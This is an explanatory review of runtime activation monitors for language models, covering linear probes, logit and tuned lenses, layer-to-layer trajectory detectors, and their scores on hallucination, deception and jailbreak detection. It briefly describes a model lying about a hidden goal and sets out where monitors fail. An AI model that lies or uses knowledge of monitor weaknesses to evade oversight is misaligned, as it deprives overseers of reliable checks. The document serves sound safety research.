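# Monitoring language models at runtime: activation trajectories across all layers compared with single-layer probes

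## What a monitor reads inside a language model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A runtime monitor checks that text, or the computation behind it, while the model is working, so that the operator can stop a bad answer before it does harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's input and output. An activation monitor is a much smaller classifier that reads the numbers the first model computes internally to produce each token.

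A classifier that reads a model's activations reuses work the model has already done. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring with a second model of comparable ability can double the cost of serving a conversation. An activation classifier may also catch different cases from a classifier that reads text. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) found simple activation classifiers competitive with text classifiers, and found no correlation between the errors of the two. A model computes a great many activations, so the designer of a monitor has to choose which ones to read.

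### How a transformer processes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the blogger nostalgebraist, gives the figures for the largest version of GPT-2, a small, older model. An embedding matrix turns each incoming token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers then modify that vector one after another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

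The running vector has a name, the residual stream, which comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer contains an attention block and a small feed-forward network. Both take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens: it copies from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The value of the stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, and the rule that links one hidden state to the next is

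h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where h(l) is the hidden state at layer l and f stands for everything that layer computes. (Each layer has its own f, and through attention f also depends on earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) The difference h(l+1) − h(l) is the layer's update. Applying the rule over and over shows that every hidden state is the embedding plus the sum of all updates so far. It is a running total, and a total does not reveal its entries. Two sentences could arrive at nearly the same hidden state by different routes, and a monitor that looked only there could not tell them apart.

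Some recent models depart from this rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel vectors per token and mixes them with a learned matrix at every layer. Kimi K3, Kimi's 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced in 2026, uses a design called Attention Residuals. In this design, the input to each block is a weighted sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier blocks, with weights that depend on the content (*Loopback Transformer*, 2026). In both models, subtracting one layer's state from the next no longer isolates what a single layer added, so a monitor built on updates would need to define an update differently.

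A language model's hidden states form a grid, with layers running up the side and token positions along the bottom. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B as its main test model. That model has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers each, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens fills 80,000 cells with about 655 million numbers. During generation, the grid grows one column at a time. The model computes the new token's column from bottom to top, using attention to draw information from the columns to its left, then chooses the next token and repeats the process. A trajectory is one column read from the first layer to the last.

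### Probes

A linear probe, in its plainest form, reads one cell. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and p is the estimated probability that something is wrong. To train the probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, save the hidden states, and adjust w and b to minimise a loss of −log p on each bad example and −log(1 − p) on each good one. They leave the language model's weights unchanged. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) justifies using a simple classifier on the grounds that a nonlinear one could reach high accuracy with a complicated boundary that corresponds to no interpretable direction in the residual stream, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if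 a flat boundary separates the two classes.

A single-layer probe requires a choice of layer. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trains a separate probe at every layer and keeps the one that scores best in cross-validation, where each portion of the data is held out from training in turn. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the best layer was near the end, at 93–97% of the depth in all four models. The choice also matters more in some models than in others. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found nearly flat performance across layers in three model families, but in Qwen2.5 some detectors did markedly worse from layer 2 to layer 20 and recovered at layer 22. Researchers who report the best single layer have already searched over depth, and they need to do that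 search on data other than the final test set, or the single-layer score will be too high.

Once trained, the probe runs during the ordinary forward pass. It turns each new token's hidden state into a score, and a score above a set threshold triggers a response such as a refusal or a closer check. A single token's score can spike for no good reason, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Their training labels cover whole exchanges, so an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. They therefore changed the loss to give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm.

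The same formula extends to several layers. A concatenation probe joins the hidden states of the chosen layers into one long vector and fits one weight per number. For all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, that makes 655,360 weights, compared with 8,192 for a single-layer probe. A concatenation probe doesn't use the order of the layers, so it would do equally well if they were joined in a different order before training.

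Other designs use the order of the tokens, the layers, or both. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, compute each layer's update for every token, join the updates into one long sequence, and feed it to an LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence step by step. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built an "axial" probe, a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

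| Part of the grid | Example | Layers read |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | Last-token probe in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* | One |
| A row: one layer, many tokens | Kramár and colleagues, who pool scores along the prompt by a mean, a maximum or learned attention | One |
| A column: one token, many layers | Concatenation probe of Cunningham and colleagues, before the running average over tokens | All |
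| The whole grid | LSTM of Damirchi and colleagues | All |
| Part of the whole grid | Axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues, on the last user and assistant turns | Six, from 30% to 90% of depth |

"Multi-layer" in a paper's summary can mean four layers or eighty, so the number of layers is worth checking, as is whether the monitor uses their order. Many monitors that contain a sequence model, including the recurrent probe of Alfano and colleagues, process the tokens in order but treat the layers as an unordered set.

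### Lenses

A lens turns an intermediate hidden state into a next-token prediction, as though the model had stopped at that layer. The version that nostalgebraist introduced, the logit lens, simply reuses the model's own last step:

logit lens of h(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling. On GPT-2 the intermediate guesses often made sense. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers favoured "oreceptor" before later ones moved to the correct "oregressive". The layer from which the guess stops changing is the settling depth.

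The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and in many models they do not. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In two other models, its top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, replacing h(l) with A(l)h(l) + b(l) before the final step. They fit the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l), without labels of right and wrong, so that the lens output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. A tuned lens therefore gives the model's provisional answer at each layer, and a monitor still needs a rule to turn the sequence of answers into an alarm.

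*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) refines this approach with the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned correction with the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. The lens picks up both the next token and words the model is disposed to produce later, but its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

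### Three kinds of failure

Hallucination, deception and jailbreaks set a monitor different tasks, and a probe that does well on one may be useless on another.

A hallucination monitor must detect answers that are wrong or unsupported. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include both kinds, since one of their datasets tests whether an answer is faithful to the documents the model was given. The label doesn't depend on what the model represents internally.

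Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues study only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence for belief: the conversation plainly contains the fact, the model states the fact once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. A knowing falsehood can therefore be true if the model is mistaken. The text alone may not show whether a model is lying. In one of their tests, two models use the same words to deny having a particular hidden goal, but one is honest and the other is lying.

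A jailbreak is a request worded to get past the model's safety training. The answer may be dangerous because it is accurate. The monitor has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text on the same topic, so Alfano and colleagues label requests and replies separately. A refusal then counts as harmless even when it follows a harmful request.

### Scores and false alarms

Most papers report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hussain and Kantarcioglu prefer it because it requires no threshold and does not depend on how many cases of each kind the dataset contains. These properties help when comparing detectors across datasets, but they are a serious weakness for deployment, because an operator has to set a threshold and bad cases are rare.

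Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones while flagging 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. That is about 11 false alarms for each correct one, even though the monitor would have an excellent AUROC.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what the operator needs than AUROC. It measures the share of bad cases a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of benign ones, and it can rank detectors differently from AUROC. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests about cybersecurity. It had the highest AUROC, 0.962, against 0.953 for a text monitor using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign sessions on validation data, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged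 2% of the benign ones, while the text monitor caught 52.7% and flagged 0.13%. If 1 request in 1,000 were bad, the probe would raise roughly 30 false alarms for each bad request it caught and the text monitor 2.5, though the text monitor's figure rests on a single flagged request out of 750.

The example also shows that a false-positive rate set on one dataset can change on another. Moving a probe to a different model is even harder. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. At a 10% false-positive rate, the transferred probe had a recall of 55.4%, compared with 82.0% for a comparable probe trained on the model it monitored. The gap in AUROC was smaller.

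A noisy probe can still be useful as a first filter. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe passed about 5.5% of live traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal.

### The question

A monitor that reads many layers can beat a single-layer probe simply because it has more inputs and more weights, and because nobody has to guess the right layer. A test of whether trajectories help should therefore compare a monitor that reads the layers in sequence with both the best single-layer probe and a plain combination of layers, using the same activations and labels.

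The second part is more demanding because any linear probe on the change between two layers is also a linear probe on the two layers concatenated: w · (h(b) − h(a)) = w · h(b) − w · h(a). Any benefit from tracking change must therefore come from a nonlinear step, such as a sequence model or a measure of an update's length or angle, or from differences being easier to learn from when data are limited. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compare a probe on the differences among four upper layers with a probe on three of the same layers concatenated.

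There are three competing views about which signals are most useful to a monitor. Damirchi and colleagues argue that updates are more informative than hidden states, because subtracting one layer from the next removes fixed content such as the identity of the words. A second view, which grew out of the lenses, is that signs of trouble appear in how the model's provisional predictions develop and how late they settle. The third is that one well-chosen layer, or a plain average of a few, contains nearly everything a monitor can use.

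## The case for tracking how activations change from layer to layer

The argument for reading updates is that most of the information a hidden state has accumulated by the middle of a model has little to do with whether an answer is right. This information includes the word at that position, the topic of the prompt and the prompt's layout. A single-layer probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data. If the wrong answers there share a vocabulary or a format, the probe can score well by detecting that pattern, and will then fail on data without it.

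Subtraction removes part of the problem. Suppose the hidden state at layer l is the sum of a fixed part c and a changing part s(l). The update is then

h(l+1) − h(l) = [c + s(l+1)] − [c + s(l)] = s(l+1) − s(l)

and c has gone. Damirchi and colleagues give a second reason for preferring updates. A hidden state shows that a feature is present, but not whether the current layer put it there, whereas an update shows what that layer is writing.

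The cancellation is only partial. Each layer computes its update from the whole hidden state, so word identity can come back in through f. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a follow-up from the same institute in Adelaide, measured how much comes back by training a regression to reconstruct an answer's wording. The regression predicted 8.6% of the variation in wording from the raw hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at the answer's last token in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. It predicted 0.7% from a 256-number summary of the updates, produced by a network already trained to pick correct answers. This supports the argument, but the comparison somewhat favors updates, because the summary may have removed some of the information about wording that the subtraction left in.

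Subtracting each layer's hidden state from the next also discards information that would be useful to a monitor. If one layer writes a signal meaning "false" into the residual stream and nothing cancels it, the signal is present in every later hidden state but in only one update. An update also omits the state it started from, and the same change may mean different things depending on that state.

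### Measuring a path

Researchers describe a trajectory, which is a path through a space with thousands of dimensions, using terms borrowed from the physics of motion. The update at layer l is u(l) = h(l+1) − h(l). Its step length ‖u(l)‖, which Damirchi and colleagues call velocity, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Acceleration is the change in step length from one layer to the next, and jerk is the change in acceleration. Arc length is the sum of all the step lengths. The step-to-step cosine compares the directions of two successive updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

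Damirchi and colleagues call the cosine "directional curvature" and describe higher values as more abrupt turns, but under their formula a high value means a nearly straight path.

A two-dimensional example shows why someone would want these measures. Suppose a model has three layers, and on every good answer the hidden state moves in a straight line through (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0). On bad answers it zigzags, half the time through (0,0), (1,2), (2,−2) and (3,0), and half the time through the mirror image, (0,0), (1,−2), (2,2) and (3,0).

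| Measure | Formula | Good path | Either bad path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | v(l) = ‖u(l)‖ | 1, 1, 1 | 2.24, 4.12, 2.24 |
| Acceleration | v(l) − v(l−1) | 0, 0 | 1.89, −1.89 |
| Step-to-step cosine | u(l) · u(l−1) / (‖u(l)‖ ‖u(l−1)‖) | 1, 1 | −0.76, −0.76 |
| Arc length | sum of all v(l) | 3 | 8.6 |

At every layer, the good state is the average of the bad states. After layer 1, for example, the bad states are (1,2) and (1,−2), and the good state is (1,0), halfway between them. Any straight boundary with both bad points on one side has the good point on that side too, so no linear single-layer probe can separate the classes. Step length, the cosine and the arc length each separate them perfectly.

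The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector succeeds by taking a length, which is a nonlinear operation, and not by subtracting. A nonlinear probe at layer 1 would also succeed, since it could measure how far the state lies from the horizontal axis. A linear probe would fail on either the concatenated activations or the updates, because the whole good path is the average of the two bad ones.

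A small change to the example makes it necessary to compare layers. The good answers now follow (0,0), (1,2), (2,2), (3,0) or its mirror image, and the bad ones stay as they were. Good and bad answers then occupy the same points at every layer, equally often, so no single-layer probe can do better than guessing. They differ only in how the points connect. The middle step has length 1 on good paths, which stay on one side of the axis, and 4.12 on bad paths, which cross it. If real hallucinations looked like this, which is an empirical question, a monitor would have to read at least two layers together.

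### Why single measures are unreliable

Damirchi and colleagues first tested the simple measures, with disappointing results. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four reasoning benchmarks in which each question has one correct answer and one or more wrong ones. For each candidate answer, they ran the model on the question and answer together and computed the measures from the resulting hidden states. They then looked for rules that would pick out the correct answers. They already knew which answers were correct when they chose these rules, which should have made the measures look better than they would in use.

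Velocity performed best. On some benchmarks it beat choosing the candidate the model assigned the highest probability, but no measure did so consistently. The results on Qwen2.5-14B were even more erratic. Restricting the path to the answer's tokens, to its last token, or to an average over tokens made the results worse. The researchers attribute the weak results to each measure reducing a vector of thousands of numbers to one, which loses the direction of the update.

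Work on single-word answers gives this some support. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, gave four models 300 questions and forced each model to read both a right and a wrong answer, such as "911" and "999" for the American emergency number. Marín then measured how far each answer shifted the hidden state at a given layer, compared with the question alone. This shift is within one layer, so it is not an update from one layer to the next. In three of the models, right and wrong answers produced shifts of nearly the same average length, within 3% of each other, but in different directions. Halfway through the layers of the two larger models, the cosine between the two shifts was 0.65 to 0.69. The fourth and smallest model showed no such divergence.

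A measure of length alone would have missed the difference. But two different words will generally shift a hidden state in different directions whether or not one of them is false. Marín included neutral questions, where facts favour neither answer, and in LLaMA-2 13B the hidden states for the two answers separated on those too. Their cosine fell to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the factual questions, so only part of the divergence can reflect whether an answer is true.

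Length has a problem of its own. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found that hidden states stay fairly short through the early and middle layers and then lengthen sharply in roughly the last quarter of the model. A step can never be shorter than the change in length it causes:

‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ ≥ | ‖h(l+1)‖ − ‖h(l)‖ |

Raw arc length therefore weights the last few layers heavily. The same study found longer hidden states when a model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly. A long path may just mean that the model is working through a hard question, perhaps correctly.

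Rescaling helps with this. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which looks for factual errors in individual steps of a medical argument, divides the length of each layer-to-layer step by the straight-line distance between the first and last layers it reads. In the two-dimensional example, the rescaled steps add up to 1 for the straight path and about 2.9 for the zigzag, however large the space. The method also divides the angles between adjacent layers by the angle between the first and last states. It then gives both sequences to a small neural network without summing them, so the network receives one entry per pair of adjacent layers from each.

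Keeping the layers separate matters when signs of an error appear in only a few of them. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) reports that hallucination in question answering often appears as a burst, a narrow band of layers where the activations take longer steps and turn more sharply. A total over all layers would dilute the burst. The same paper found that right and wrong answers become harder to tell apart when the change spreads over many late layers. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also criticizes coarse summaries, and compares correct and incorrect responses layer by layer and at each relative position in the text.

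### Learning from the updates themselves

Because simple measures failed, Damirchi and colleagues trained a network on the full updates to learn which patterns predict a correct answer. Their LSTM takes the first token's updates from the bottom layer to the top, then the second token's, and so on. With 50 tokens and 32 layers, the sequence contains 1,600 vectors. A final linear layer turns the LSTM's last output into a probability that the answer is correct. The network has 4.76 million parameters, about 0.06% as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and it added 16% to processing time in an unoptimised test.

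*Reasoning Errors* describes the same network as bidirectional, meaning that it processes the sequence from both ends. It can therefore score only a finished answer, so an operator who wanted to interrupt a response midway would need a one-way version.

In the main test, the LSTM detector was trained on one benchmark and tested on eight others, then compared with a linear probe on the last token at the middle layer. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions, the LSTM averaged 79.3% on the unseen benchmarks and the probe 70.5%. The LSTM also beat the probe for each of the seven other training sets, though by margins that ranged from 0.8 to 11.7 points. On Qwen2.5-14B the margins were larger, between 9 and 17 points, but each training set had only three unseen benchmarks.

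In the headline result, the detector trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This looks odd, because the detector trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the LSTM averages 76.8% and the probe 72.6%, so the LSTM still leads, but by less than half as much.

The middle layer might also have been a poor choice for the probe. An appendix to the paper repeats the test for every layer in the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B, using three of the training sets. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, the best layer scores 71.9% when the probe is trained on ARC-Challenge, 73.8% on ARC-Easy and 69.2% on OpenBookQA. These scores are one or two points above the middle layer's and well below the LSTM's 79.6%, 77.8% and 78.4%, even though choosing the layer by its test scores favors the probe. But the search left out the lower half of the model, and when *Reasoning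 Errors* later searched all 32 layers, the best ones were mostly just below the middle.

The LSTM also compared well with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adapts the language model to a task by training a small set of extra weights. When both were trained on ARC-Easy, the LSTM beat LoRA on five of six benchmarks. On StoryCloze, which involves choosing the ending of a short story, it scored 95.0% against LoRA's 83.8%. LoRA did slightly better on BoolQ.

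All of these benchmarks are teacher-forced, meaning that the researchers supplied the answers and the model only processed them. The model may assign a low probability to a wrong answer that someone else wrote, and that low probability may be what disturbs the trajectory. The model assigns a higher probability to an answer it generates itself, so the disturbance could be weaker or absent. A runtime monitor has to catch errors in the model's own reasoning, which Damirchi and colleagues leave to future work.

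### Which ingredient produces the gain

The LSTM differs from the linear probe in at least four ways: it reads every layer, reads every token, uses their order, and works on updates. Damirchi and colleagues removed these differences one at a time. The figures below are average percentage accuracies on unseen benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
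|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM on updates, all layers and tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| LSTM, middle layer only, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | not tested |
| LSTM, all layers, last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | not tested |
| Updates as an unordered set | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM on hidden states, all layers and tokens | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

The strongest evidence is for reading many layers. An LSTM that reads only the middle layer does no better than the linear probe, even though it reads more tokens and is a far more flexible network. When it reads all the layers but only the last token, it recovers nearly all of the gain over the probe after training on ARC-Easy and about a third of it after training on ARC-Challenge.

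The evidence on order is harder to interpret. The unordered version, which passes each update through a small network and averages the results, scores 3.6 to 6.1 points lower than the LSTM. But it averages over tokens and layers together, so it discards the order of the words as well as the order of the layers. It also discards which layer each update came from, which a concatenation probe would keep. One could test whether the order of the layers matters by shuffling them in the same way for every token, keeping the word order unchanged, and retraining the LSTM.

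Subtraction, the step that gives the method its rationale, has the weakest support. The LSTM did better with plain hidden states than with updates after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6% against 79.3%), about the same after ARC-Easy, and much worse after OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). Averaged over the three training sets, updates lead by less than one point. The researchers attribute the poor OpenBookQA result to the dataset's format. Its questions usually come with a paragraph of facts, and a network reading hidden states could have learned to rely on that paragraph. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that updates offer some protection against unusual training data. With only three training sets, it's hard to say how often that protection would matter.

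In toxicity detection, the LSTM also contributed more than the use of updates. The researchers trained on RealToxicityPrompts and tested transfer on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech built so that keywords are of little use. On ToxiGen, the LSTM on updates beat the linear probe by 4.6 to 19.2 points across four models. The LSTM on hidden states beat it by 2.4 to 18.0 points, and outperformed the LSTM on updates in Qwen2.5-14B. On fresh examples from the training dataset, the LSTM on hidden states was the better of the two in every model. Of these tests, toxicity detection is the closest to the jailbreak problem, for which other researchers track a harmfulness signal as it rises and fades across layers.

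### A retest with a better probe

*Reasoning Errors* repeated the comparison with a fairer baseline, a linear probe on whichever of the 32 layers did best on held-out data from the training benchmark. It also used a different scoring rule, under which a detector gets credit for a question only if it ranks the correct answer above all the wrong ones. Its percentages are therefore lower than the original paper's, and the two sets can't be compared directly.

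On Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM on updates still outperformed the probe on unseen benchmarks for five of six training sets, by 3 to 12.6 points. The exception was ARC-Challenge, the source of the original headline figure, where the probe transferred slightly better, 64.1% against 63.2%. The advantage was not consistent across models. Averaged over three training sets and eight reasoning benchmarks, the LSTM on updates led by 2.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, tied on Qwen2.5-14B and trailed by 2.5 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The preprint of *Truth as a Trajectory* said in its abstract that the method uncovers "geometric invariants". Damirchi and colleagues changed this to "structural patterns" in the version published in July 2026, a milder phrase that fits the evidence better.

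With detectors trained on reasoning questions, updates and the probe each did better on two of four datasets of factual errors. Three of the datasets contain completions in which the wrong options change a single fact. Updates did better on the sets drawn from Wikipedia and news, while the probe did better on the set drawn from expert text. The probe also did better on VitaminC, which tests whether a claim agrees with a piece of evidence. On all three completion sets, Llama's own probability for each answer outperformed both detectors, and it requires no probe.

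The follow-up also tested whether step length matters by rescaling every update to length 1, so that the LSTM received only directions, and retraining it. With ARC-Challenge as the training set, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 64.9% to 53.7%. With ARC-Easy, it barely changed, from 71.7% to 71.6%, and accuracy on factual errors rose by 2.5 points. Length evidently helps in some settings, even though rules based on length alone failed, but building a monitor on it would be rash.

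More importantly, updates work much better when the detector also has information about the states they start from. *Reasoning Errors* adds two small modules to the LSTM, both of which take hidden states from six layers in the middle and upper part of the model as input. One maps the state at the answer's last token to the nearest of 128 learned codes, which roughly indicates the region the state occupies. The other reduces the direction of the state at each answer token to eight numbers per layer. Together they raised transfer by 7 to 12 points over updates alone on Llama-3.1-8B, and the full detector also beat both simpler methods on average on the two Qwen models. An LSTM four times as wide still performed far worse, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

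This result doesn't fit well with the pure form of the view, because putting back a restricted version of the hidden states should not have helped so much if they were mostly a nuisance. The added readers don't use the order of their layers, and they don't need many of them. The detector averaged 75.6% on reasoning with six layers from the middle third of the model, and 74.0% with all 32. On factual errors, using all 32 was better by 2.4 points. In both cases, the LSTM alongside them still read the updates at every layer.

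### Comparing each update with attention

A second line of work keeps the updates but summarizes each one with a single number meant to show its source. Attention brings in information from the context, while the feed-forward network mostly supplies what the model learned in training. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that the balance between the two might shift when a model makes something up.

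Measuring the balance directly is awkward, because the feed-forward network works on the output of attention and may only amplify it. They therefore measure it indirectly, by a score that they compute for each token at each layer:

1. Take the layer's update for the token.
2. Measure how strongly the update points along the hidden state of each token in the context, and convert these values into proportions with a softmax.
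3. Average the layer's attention over all its heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, to get a second set of proportions: how much the token attended to each token in the context.
4. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of proportions.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two distributions P and Q are. With M = (P + Q)/2 as their midpoint, it is

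JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The score is 0 if the attention weights and the update's proportions along the context tokens are identical, and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose there are three context tokens, and attention gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the update points along them in the same proportions, the score is 0. If the proportions are reversed to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is about 0.37.

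Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drives the update and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network dominates it. This interpretation is imprecise because attention transforms what it copies before adding it to the stream, so an update can come entirely from attention and still not point along the hidden states it drew on. One of their ablations also shows that most of the signal doesn't depend on the attention proportions. When they replaced these with equal weights for all tokens, which leaves a measure of how concentrated the update's direction is, AUROC on Gemma-2-9B fell only from between 0.80 and 0.84 to between 0.77 and 0.80.

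The method averages each layer's scores over the tokens of the answer, leaving one number per layer. A small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters turns these numbers into a probability. The probe therefore covers every layer of the model (42 in Gemma-2-9B) with an input about a hundredth the size of one hidden state. Each layer has its own input, so the network can learn which layers matter, but its design does not represent their order.

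In Qwen2.5-7B, the score is low in the first few layers, peaks around layers 10 to 15 and falls again after layer 21. The pattern is much the same on four datasets. The best single layer, layer 11, distinguished hallucinated from correct answers on the HaluEval benchmark with an AUROC of 0.769. Combining all the layers raised the AUROC to 0.800.

Zhang and colleagues tested ICR Probe against five other detectors on three models and four question-answering datasets. It had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations, with scores from 0.73 to 0.84. The closest competitor was generally SAPLMA, an earlier classifier that reads the hidden state at a chosen layer. ICR Probe beat SAPLMA by 2.5 points on average and by the most on SQuAD with Gemma-2 (0.814 against 0.718), but SAPLMA scored higher on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. They didn't test a probe on the concatenated layers, so the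 results don't establish whether the improvement came from using updates or just from reading more layers.

Zhang and colleagues removed a third of the layers at a time from the Gemma-2 probe. Every removal reduced performance, which is some evidence that the useful signal is spread across layers. Performance fell most without the middle third on three datasets, and without the top third on HaluEval.

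ICR Probe transferred to unseen datasets better than competing probes, but unevenly. Its AUROC fell by 8.6% on average, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. On Llama-3, probes trained on the other three datasets reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.63 on TriviaQA, not far above chance.

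Averaging over tokens also limits the probe's usefulness during generation. When the researchers applied it to single tokens, it estimated the probability that the invented answer "18.5 hectares" was correct as 0.04 at "hectares" but 0.99 at the digit 8. It detected errors at some of the words that gave the answer but was unreliable at other tokens.

The HaluEval results need particular caution. *Reasoning Errors* excluded that dataset after finding that a classifier using only the words in each answer, and no information from the model, could separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.966. ICR Probe's best AUROC on HaluEval is 0.844, and a later retest of the method gave a much weaker result.

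## The case for tracking where predictions settle

A detector that uses updates needs labelled examples to learn what thousands of numbers per layer mean. A lens produces a more readable trajectory without labels, by converting each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The trajectory is then a series of provisional answers in ordinary words, from the first layer to the last. On the second view, a monitor should check this series for signs of a bad answer. A sound answer should appear at some layer and persist through the later ones, while a bad one may appear late, waver, or replace a better one.

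### Two definitions of settling depth

Let p(l) be the lens distribution at layer l, and let L be the last layer. Researchers define settling depth either by the top token or by a distance:

- Top-token form: the smallest l such that p(l) and every later distribution have the same top token as p(L).
- Distance form: the smallest l such that D(p(j), p(L)) ≤ g for every layer j from l to L.

D is usually the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and g is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

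Suppose a six-layer model is completing "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens have any probability. The figures are invented.

| Layer | "the" | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | Top token | Distance to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | the | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | the | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Canberra | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Sydney | 0.63 |
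| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Sydney | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | Canberra | 0 |

The top-token settling depth is 6, because "Sydney" still leads at layer 5. With g = 0.5, the distance form gives 5, because "Canberra" already has enough probability at that layer to make the two distributions close. The distance form can therefore count a prediction as settled while the wrong word is still ahead. The top-token form avoids this but ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 0.8.

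A variant in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses entropy instead of a comparison with the final layer. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The "collapse depth" is the first layer where entropy falls below a threshold. In the table, layer 1 confidently predicts "the" and has an entropy of only 0.57 bits, so a threshold of 0.6 would give a collapse depth of 1.

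*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. A prediction can therefore appear to settle later with a lens that covers the full vocabulary than with one restricted to the answer letters.

### The lens affects the answer

Measured settling depth depends heavily on the lens. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, computed top-token settling depth for the same examples with the logit lens and with a tuned lens. On GPT-2 the rank correlation between the two was −0.08, so late settling under one lens did not predict late settling under the other. On Llama-3-8B it was 0.24. Even two trained lenses gave different results on the 8B model. Settling depths from a low-rank tuned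 lens had a rank correlation of about 0.53 with those from the full tuned lens, which were four to five layers earlier on average.

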